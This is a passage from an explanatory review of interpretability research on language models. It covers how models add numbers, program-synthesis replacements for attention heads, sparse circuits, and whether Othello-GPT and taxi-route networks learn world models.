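Feucht and colleagues did find the circle of months in Llama3.1-8b, throughout the network at the position of the month's name. At the last position, where the model computes the answer, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. The model seems to represent months in a circle as inputs and outputs, but to do the addition in between in another form. Earlier work traces such shapes to the statistics of text, so a circle can arise whether or not any computation depends on it.

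The model's errors could have raised doubts about the circle before anyone examined its internals. When Feucht and colleagues asked it for the month up to 24 months after a given one, it got every question right if the month's number plus the number of months added was at most 12, but only 55 per cent right if the sum was larger. On a circle, four months after November is no harder to find than four months after January. The model even did better on these month questions than on explicit modular arithmetic such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?".

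A probe or a plot can show that information has a certain shape at a certain place in the model. But several algorithms may be compatible with that shape, and the model may compute the answer somewhere else. This is also true of the number helix, so its effect on the answer matters more than how well it fits the model's activations.

### Heuristics that add up to an algorithm

Neurons that each look like a heuristic can together carry out Fourier addition. Suppose a model is adding *a* and *b*, and one neuron computes cos(2π*a*/10) · cos(2π*b*/10). It responds most strongly when both numbers end in 0 or both end in 5, so a researcher would probably classify it as a rule about last digits. A second neuron computes sin(2π*a*/10) · sin(2π*b*/10), and responds most strongly when both numbers end in 2 or 3, or both in 7 or 8. Neither neuron tracks the sum, but subtracting the second output from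 the first gives cos(2π(*a* + *b*)/10), which is highest when the sum ends in 0. For 2 + 8, the neurons output about 0.10 and −0.90, and the difference is 1.

Some neurons in layer 18 resemble these. Llama's MLPs are *gated*, so each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from its input. In one neuron with period 5, the first quantity is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by five. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic about remainders, but together with the other neurons in its group, it helps produce the sum's remainder for every combination of inputs. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons separated the two inputs this way, with one quantity depending on each. The multiplication may be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. But GPT-J has no gated MLPs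 and would need another way to multiply, and in ordinary sums all 28 of the Llama neurons mixed the two inputs.

The two accounts also differ in how far the mechanism should generalize. An addition algorithm should work for anything the model can turn into a number, including months, while rules for particular sums would not need to. The shared neurons are evidence for an algorithm, and so is the helix's success on numbers left out of the fit. But the algorithm has a limited range. GPT-J represents numbers of 100 or more differently from smaller ones, and when only the 28 neurons were active in layer 18, Llama's additional errors were mostly in sums of two large numbers.

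Some heuristics are not part of a wave. A neuron with a period of 100 that responds to answers between 150 and 180 would also respond to answers between 50 and 80, so a neuron that responds only to the first range does not have that period. Some of the rules Nikankin and colleagues describe, such as one for two identical operands, also have no obvious place in Fourier addition. For small sums in Llama3.1-8b, the best-supported view is that the heuristics and the algorithm largely describe the same neurons, but that some rules fit only the heuristic description.

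Other models may add differently. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 directions in Google's Gemma4-12B that control its answers to two-digit sums. The eleven directions closest to Fourier features had 23 per cent of the full effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama3.1-8b. However, Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, and the researchers measured it in layer 43 of 48, where nine of the 22 directions feed directly into the choice of the next digit. Earlier layers could therefore still use circles. The other 13 directions carry the whole number. When two answers shared their first digit, swapping these directions between them kept that digit and changed the second to the other answer's in 77.6 per cent of cases, so Gemma had computed both digits before it wrote the first.

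### Evidence from wrong answers

A model that adds using Fourier features should make particular mistakes. If Kantamneni and Tegmark's four circles counted equally, a candidate answer's distance from the right answer would determine its score as follows.

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
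| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

An answer that is off by 10 scores almost as well as the right one, because the two differ only in their position on the largest circle. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Its scores also tend to decline for larger numbers, which explains why low answers are more common.

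A model that used the school method could also be off by 10 if it failed to carry a one. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers that were too low by 10 were not especially common when the last digits added up to more than ten. Fourier addition has no separate carrying step, since the circle with period 100 adds the whole numbers at once. This fits the earlier finding that Llama3.1-8b hardly needed the coordinates that supposedly held its carry. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used probes to read carries almost perfectly from layer 19 of a related Llama model, but did not test whether the model uses them.

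The problems that Nikankin and colleagues' model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push toward the right answer was weaker. The team had expected the model to fail on problems that too few rules cover. This result is compatible with either description. The errors on months fit the two-step account of Feucht and colleagues more specifically. When the model gave a wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", inserting its activations into an ordinary sum still revealed the correct total, here 30, in 63 per cent of cases, which means that the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

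Results for multiplication are less uniform. Wen and colleagues had found that in sums of ten-digit numbers, wrong digits are often off by one and cluster where a small error in the columns to the right would change the carry. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small language models and did not find this clustering. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7 per cent of wrong tens digits matched the correct digit in being odd or even, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance. For 27 × 34 = 918, the wrong answer 938 would fit this pattern, but 928 would not.

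This would be expected if the model represented each digit by waves and the period-2 wave were the most reliable. But separate rules for odd and even digits would produce the same errors, so the pattern is not evidence for an algorithm over heuristics, or the reverse. In the highest columns of the largest products, most errors were off by one instead. The effect on tens digits was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 per cent, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models tested, which got fewer than 30 per cent of the problems right. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers, and propose interventions to test whether Qwen3.5-2B tracks parity separately from the exact digit.

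## Parts of language models replaced by code

The studies of arithmetic began with a task and searched the model for the parts that perform it. Researchers can also begin with one part and look for a program that predicts what it does on any text. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for every attention head in four language models. They had another language model write the programs, then ran many of them in place of the heads.

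### What an attention head computes

An attention head first computes two lists of numbers for every position in the text, a *query* and a *key*. To score a pair of positions, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √d, where d is the length of the lists. A function called softmax then turns each position's scores into proportions that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become 0.88 and 0.12. If the table Q contains all the queries and K all the keys, the result is

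A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d).

This table is the head's *attention pattern*. Each row shows how strongly one position draws on the others. The head also computes a third list at every position, called the *value*, and gives each position a mixture of these values, weighted by the numbers in its row. The pattern therefore determines which positions the head takes information from, but not what that information is. Hayes and colleagues wrote programs only for the pattern.

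### From attention patterns to Python

1. They ran the model on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and recorded the head's attention patterns.
2. They kept the strongest 2.5 per cent of the entries and listed them as pairs of tokens in a prompt. For one head in GPT-2's first layer, the list showed that "followed" gave 99.8 per cent of its attention to itself, and most other words did much the same.
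3. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns an attention pattern. The function could use standard software for analysing grammar.
4. They scored the function against the real patterns, showed Claude its best and worst results, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version did better on new sentences.

The score divides the overlap between the two patterns by their combined extent:

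Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted).

If a head splits its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two words and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent. Each row of attention adds up to 1, so a score of 79 per cent means the program puts about 88 per cent of the attention in the right places.

Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM*, a web page from an earlier stage of the project, give three short examples of such programs. One of them, simplified and with new variable names, is:

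```
def grammar_pattern(sentence):
    words = parse(sentence)
    A = table_of_zeros(len(words))
    for w in words:
        for d in w.dependents:
            A[w.place, d.place] = 1
            A[d.place, w.place] = 1
    return divide_rows_by_sums(A)
```

In "the dog chased a cat", "dog" is grammatically linked to "the" and "chased", so the program splits the attention from "dog" equally between those two words. The pattern includes links to later words, so it suits a model such as BERT, which reads in both directions, rather than GPT-2, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The program is short because it uses the spaCy library to parse the sentence, and spaCy's parser is itself a trained neural network.

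### How well the programs matched

The library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, and cost about $150 to produce. Hayes and colleagues also tried the programs on heads other than the ones they were written for. A program written for a different head was the best match for 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent of those in TinyLlama. Choosing the best match for each head from the library raised TinyLlama's average score from 28 to 67 per cent.

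Most programs were poor descriptions of the heads they were written for, but a few general ones fitted many heads. In GPT-2, a large share of heads attend mainly to the first token. Researchers call this an *attention sink*, because a head can direct its attention there when there is nothing useful to copy.

The table gives the average score of the best program for each head. It also compares the effect on *perplexity* of inserting the programs with that of deleting the same heads. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

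| Model | Heads | Average score | Perplexity with programs, compared with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 144 | 69% | Lower at every level tested |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | The same up to about a quarter of heads, then lower |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 79% | Lower at every level tested |

An appendix to the paper gives lower averages for the first two models, 61 and 67 per cent. BERT's 144 heads were much harder to match, and most scored low.

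### Replacing the heads

Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first. After they replaced a quarter of the heads (36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama), the average rise in perplexity on TinyStories was as low as 16 per cent. As a control, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical one for a head that attends to the first token. With these mismatched programs, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

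This control gives little evidence about whether the details of a good attention pattern matter, because a bad pattern can do harm of its own. A head that attends mostly to the first token adds little to the model's computation, but a wrong program can make it copy content from other tokens to positions where later layers don't normally receive it. Deleting the heads is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs did better than deletion throughout, so they preserve something that the models use. In TinyLlama, they did no better than deletion for the first quarter of the heads.

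The models also answered multiple-choice questions on science, everyday physics and social situations. Replacing up to 30 or 40 per cent of the heads with programs did not significantly lower the models' accuracy. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. Their own comparison weakens this conclusion, because deleting heads preserved accuracy about as well as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Each test also had 200 questions, so chance alone can shift a score by several percentage points.

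### Does the head run the program?

Even a perfect match would not show how the head produces its pattern. The program starts from the text, while the head starts from activations computed by earlier layers. Nothing in the head corresponds to a call to spaCy or a loop over words. Hayes and colleagues call the replacement an interchange intervention, but the inserted pattern comes from the program rather than from running the network on another input. The test treats the head as a single step and checks only its output, so two programs that produce the same pattern by different steps would pass equally well, as with the two algorithms for XOR.

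*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the kind of substitute network that researchers used to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test used a small model built from logical operations, so the correct answer was known. The substitute could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step rules and still match the model's behaviour.

A program may also match a head only on the kind of text that researchers tried. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) studied heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. Earlier work had found that one of these heads measures the width of a line by attending from each line break to the previous one. On other text, the same head links the tokens that make up a long word, and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". A program written from text with no long words or years would capture only one of these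 three jobs. When Luger and colleagues tested each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the examples had suggested a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999.

Another head in Claude responds to places that don't belong together. When a sentence lists five cities as belonging to one country and one of them is foreign, the head attends from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98 per cent of the time. A program with a table of cities and countries could reproduce this. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. When the researchers changed Ivory Coast to Zambia, attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. To predict the attention to "a" from the text alone, a program would also have to reproduce what the earlier head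 does.

A successful replacement is therefore evidence that the program's attention pattern is close enough to the head's, on the texts tried, for the rest of the model to still work. The program may capture nearly everything there is to know about a head that always attends to the previous token. But if a head depends on what earlier layers have computed, the program describes a correlation between text and attention without explaining the mechanism that produces it.

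### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which short programs should be easier to find than in ordinary ones. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers.

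To find the circuit for a task, a computer searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it, with every other part frozen at its average activation. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections:

- In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
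- An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore looks back to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

Unlike the Python programs for attention patterns, this explanation covers the values that the head moves and the MLP that prepares them.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. They also predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with too many. Both predictions held for the full model, and the long lists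 also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Huang and colleagues' bracket-counting programs avoid such dilution by comparing shares with the start marker's share.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same search found in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Part of this gap may depend on the search method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that neurons can describe circuits in ordinary models as compactly as the features researchers usually extract for this purpose.

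For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model's predictions worse. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same capability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

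They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect.

### Small circuits can mislead too

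Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task, so the model uses those parts, but it may not use them in the way the isolated circuit does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on models trained on simple stories, then used the search to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, although the model had never learned this rule. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten parts.

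In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two people in the examples used to search for circuits always differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Many circuits did the latter and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81 per cent of those cases, so it can't have relied on that shortcut.

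Drori blames the search, not sparse training. Drori also set removed parts to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. With averages, the circuit for "he" or "she" had around 100 parts.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a Python condition that picks out those places. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the condition is that the current token is "import" or "from". A condition passes if the weight retains at least three quarters of its effect on the model's error when it is kept only where the condition holds, and at most a quarter when it is kept only elsewhere.

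On fresh text, 15 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights in OpenAI's model reliably passed, as did 9.6 per cent in Drori's sparse model. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. These conditions describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes, so even a complete set of them could not be run as a program in place of the model.

### How much of a language model is code

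An attention program replaces only the weights that produce a head's queries and keys. In GPT-2-small, these weights make up about 14 million of the model's roughly 124 million parameters, or 11 per cent. Replacing a quarter of the heads therefore makes less than 3 per cent of the parameters unnecessary, and the programs are approximate. In all three models, many heads scored below 60 per cent, and Hayes and colleagues attribute most of the decline in accuracy at higher levels of replacement to these heads. The original weights still produce the values that the heads move and the outputs of the MLPs, which perform most of the computation in the arithmetic circuits described earlier.

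## The board state inside a network trained on Othello moves

A network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello could learn to continue them by using statistical patterns or by computing where the discs are. Since 2022, researchers have asked whether one such network, Othello-GPT, contains a model of the board, and whether it computes that model by a general procedure. The evidence is much stronger for the model than for the procedure.

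Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. The four central squares start filled, and black moves first. A new disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, black can open at C5 (row C, column 5), trapping white's disc at D5 between the new disc and black's disc at E5, so D5 turns black. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but it is harder to work out who holds each square because a disc can change colour many times.

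### Reading the board and changing it

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check for memorization, they trained another network without any games that open at C5, and its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

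They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer, which was not much better than linear probes did on an untrained network. Small non-linear probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares in the best layer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe might itself compute the board from a record of the moves. But the same kind of probe was wrong for about 26 per cent of squares on an untrained network, so training must have added something.

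To test whether the network uses the board state, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed the same board with one disc's colour changed. They repeated this in each later layer because those layers also draw on information from before the change. They then compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong and missing moves as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have learned the answers for those boards from similar positions in its training data.

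### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work almost perfectly if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move. These labels raised accuracy in the best layer from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

The old labels had hidden this because a disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Working out a disc's colour from whose it is and whose turn it is is a version of the XOR problem, which no linear function can solve, so the non-linear probes could have been translating "mine" and "yours" into black and white. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the new labels.

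Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations in each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors per position, and removing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without intervention. This is stronger evidence than a match from distributed alignment search, which trains its map to produce the desired outputs. The probes were trained only to read the board, so their training didn't ensure that adding their directions would produce the right moves.

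The representation also has more structure than a list of separate facts about squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced the linear probes' 192 directions, one for each pair of square and label, with a description of each square, a description of each label and a rule for combining them. This needed just over half as many parameters and was still 99 per cent accurate. The descriptions of the squares reflected the board's rows and columns, and edits to several squares at once left almost no errors.

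Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once. In one pair of games, the second game removed trapped discs instead of changing their colour. Directions from a probe for ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as directions from that game's own probe. In another pair, the rules were the same but the second game scrambled the names of the squares. A single rotation of the activations converted one game's representation into the other's, and the network then predicted moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly. The board representation is therefore not tied to particular tokens, or entirely to one set of rules.

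### A rule for one column

None of these experiments shows how the network computes the board from the moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as moves to run the obvious program, which keeps a board and updates it after every move. This network has only eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

In 2024, a team that included two people who later co-wrote *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found neurons that follow rules about particular squares. One neuron in an early layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. These squares form a column with A4 at the top. D4 is one of the starting squares, so it is never empty.

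The table shows how the rule applies to two positions. In the first, the new disc at A4 traps B4 and C4 against the opponent's disc at D4. In the second, B4 to E4 are all mine and F4 is empty, so A4 traps nothing in this column. The move is still legal because it traps discs along row A.

| Position | B4 | C4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before A4 | mine | mine | yours |
| First, after A4 | yours | yours | yours |
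| Second, before A4 | mine | mine | mine |
| Second, after A4 | mine | mine | mine |
| The neuron's push in both | yours | yours | yours |

The neuron's output is correct in the first position and wrong for all three squares in the second, where other parts of the network have to outweigh it. An exact rule would check who holds B4, C4 and D4. But Nanda and colleagues found that the network's information about which squares are empty is already 98.9 per cent accurate right after its first attention step, while its information about who holds the occupied ones keeps improving over several layers. The neuron may test only whether squares are occupied because accurate information about who holds them isn't available yet.

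### Rules for legal moves

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a *decision tree*, which predicts the neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. With at most four questions in a row, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by one of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own.

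Replacing the well-described neurons in whole layers with their trees left the network able to predict legal moves accurately, whereas removing those neurons caused a sharp drop in accuracy. Another test switched off only the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the positions where that pattern made it legal, and in 8 per cent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but the move usually remained fairly likely, so the network must have other ways to recognize that it is legal.

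A collection of such patterns is weaker evidence against a general procedure than it looks. A short program can check for legal moves by looping over squares, directions and distances. Without the loop, the same program is a list of 960 patterns, one for each possible combination of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. A transformer checks these patterns in parallel, so even an exact implementation of the general rule could look like many separate neurons for particular squares. The neuron for A4 is different, because its rule would be wrong in some positions even as one line of a longer program.

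The rules for legal moves also depend on the internal board. Trees that got their inputs from the network's activations, through linear probes, worked about as well as trees that used the true board. But the network doesn't seem to rely on the complete board in every position. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves could increasingly be read from an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves. Editing the internal board still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network seems to use the board alongside these simpler rules.

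### Other networks and other games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the same data. All of them predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time when trained on the full set of random games, but error rates ranged from 34 to 77 per cent when they were trained on only 2,000 games. Pretraining on ordinary text often made results worse. Even with the full data, error rates rose to between 3 and 6 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

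Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could translate one model's activations into another's with high similarity. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. However, they compared the last layer, which feeds directly into the choice of move, so models that predict the same moves could be similar there even if they reached them in different ways. The comparison shows that the result isn't limited to one architecture, but the interventions remain better evidence that a network uses a board.

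The training games matter more than the architecture. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games between people, and it chose an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues of a network trained on such games. The network accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Championship players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games sees far less of what the rules allow.

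Even the network trained on random games becomes less reliable as a game goes on. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves, rather than checking only whether its top choice is legal. The total was low early on but reached 7.1 per cent by move 58. The linear probes also become less accurate near the end of a game, so errors in the internal board may be part of the reason.

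### From a board to a world model

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the case for a world model with a story. While you play Othello, something you can't see keeps calling out legal moves. You discover a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the state of your game, and you conclude that the caller keeps track of the board and bases its calls on it. That conclusion is hard to avoid if you move a seed and the calls change to match the new arrangement.

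The argument for Othello-GPT has the same form. A simple probe can read the board from the network's activations, and changing those activations to represent a different board changes the predicted moves as the rules require. The network therefore computes the board and uses it to choose moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and credits the network with a model of the game that includes the rules as well as the board.

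The local rules cast doubt only on this last step. The seeds show that the caller has a board, but not how it decides which seeds to change after a move. The interventions can't show how the network computes its board from the moves either, because they overwrite the board after the network has computed it. They test only how the network uses the board to predict legal moves.

Whether the network has a world model therefore depends partly on the definition. Chawla and colleagues require only a representation from which the current state can be recovered, and Othello-GPT has one. Li and colleagues, in their later paper on what counts as a world model, also require only a model of the current state. They acknowledge that Othello-GPT uses brittle heuristics as well, and conclude that in such cases the world model explains only part of a network's behaviour. Other networks may not represent even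 the board completely. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks retrained to output the board often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

### Are heuristics all there is?

One reply is that a model made of heuristics is still a model. The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. Later layers use the outputs of earlier heuristics, so a network can handle new situations by combining heuristics in new ways. On this view, a world model or even a planning process can consist of heuristics, as Othello-GPT's model of the board seems to. The essay allows that we could ignore these details and say that the network has learned a model of Othello. But models of the real world will be imperfect,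 and the heuristics would help explain where they fail.

Almost nothing could count against this view. The essay concedes that any computation can be broken down into heuristics if there is no limit on their number. A logic gate is a simple local function, so every program on an ordinary computer would qualify as a set of heuristics, including the exact move-by-move procedure that Othello-GPT seems to lack.

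The essay replies that its claim about interpretability is testable, because it predicts that people will be able to understand the breakdown into heuristics. But simple parts don't guarantee that people can understand the whole. A processor made of billions of logic gates is very hard to understand without knowing its design, even though each gate is easy to understand.

The view becomes testable if its supporters limit how complicated the heuristics may be. Singh and colleagues allowed four questions in a row, and more than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not meet their standard. Some of these neurons may follow longer rules, and others may be part of a different mechanism. Singh and colleagues mention Maar's finding of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not consist of such rules. According to the essay, simple heuristics are also easier to find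 than complicated structures, so researchers would probably find many of them even in a network that relied mainly on something else.

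## Predicting orbits and taxi routes with and without the underlying law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also covers cases that Kepler's description leaves out, such as how an orbit changes if something pushes the planet. Newton's law is therefore a causal world model, while an ellipse only summarizes a path. Othello-GPT's internal board models the current state of the game. Experiments with taxi routes and planetary orbits test whether networks also learn the structure that determines what happens next.

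### The missing street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained some networks on shortest routes and others on random walks. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes the networks produced for new pairs of intersections were valid. One network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

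The researchers then drew the map implied by a network's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The map for the random-walk network had streets that ran in impossible directions or would need flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

Detours also caused failures. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of moves with the legal move the network ranked lowest, the proportion of the shortest-route network's routes that were valid fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent of moves, it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk network was more robust, but only 51 per cent of its routes were valid when they replaced three quarters of its moves. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

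For the random-walk network, that conclusion was wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged its activations at each intersection and used the averages to identify where the taxi was. This worked at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. In 200 test cases, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent after edits with random intersections. At intersections left out of their training, probes predicted which intersection a turn would lead to with 89.2 per cent accuracy. The network therefore has a map that includes the effects of its own moves.

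The network fails because its activations stop identifying the correct intersection. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the activations. The signal for the correct intersection weakens late in long rides that are still far from their destination, a situation that rarely occurs in training. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not at the correct one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success in their version of the detour test rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so most of the fragility remained.

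The original verdict is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. By the same 90 per cent standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in one of them and 17.1 per cent in another. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that denying that a network has a world model requires either evidence from its internals or a reason to think that the behavioural test reveals everything the network can do, but the reconstructed map provided neither.

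### The inductive bias probe

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked how a network generalizes when it learns a new task. If the network has learned that certain inputs lead to the same state of the world, it should treat those inputs alike in any new task that depends on the state. An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when the data allow several. The *inductive bias probe* tests whether this tendency follows the true state. It has little in common with the small readout models called probes elsewhere.

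In a simple case, a walker starts at the first of five positions on a line. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2.

1. The researchers invent a task by assigning 0 or 1 at random to every position.
2. They *fine-tune* a copy of the network on 100 examples of this task, which means that they continue its training on the new data.
3. They record its predictions for other sequences of moves.
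4. They repeat this for 100 tasks, starting from the original network each time.

Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m the network after fine-tuning on one of the tasks. The probe yields two scores, with probabilities taken over tasks and pairs of inputs:

- respecting state: P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))
- distinguishing state: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

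A network that always answers 1 would get a perfect first score and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The examples may not reveal the value of every position, and either answer is then acceptable as long as it is consistent, so the probe doesn't measure accuracy.

With continuous states, such as the positions of planets, two inputs rarely share a state exactly. The general version therefore measures how well the prediction for one input can be predicted from the prediction for another:

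I(x, x′) = −min over h of E[loss(h(m(x)), m(x′))],

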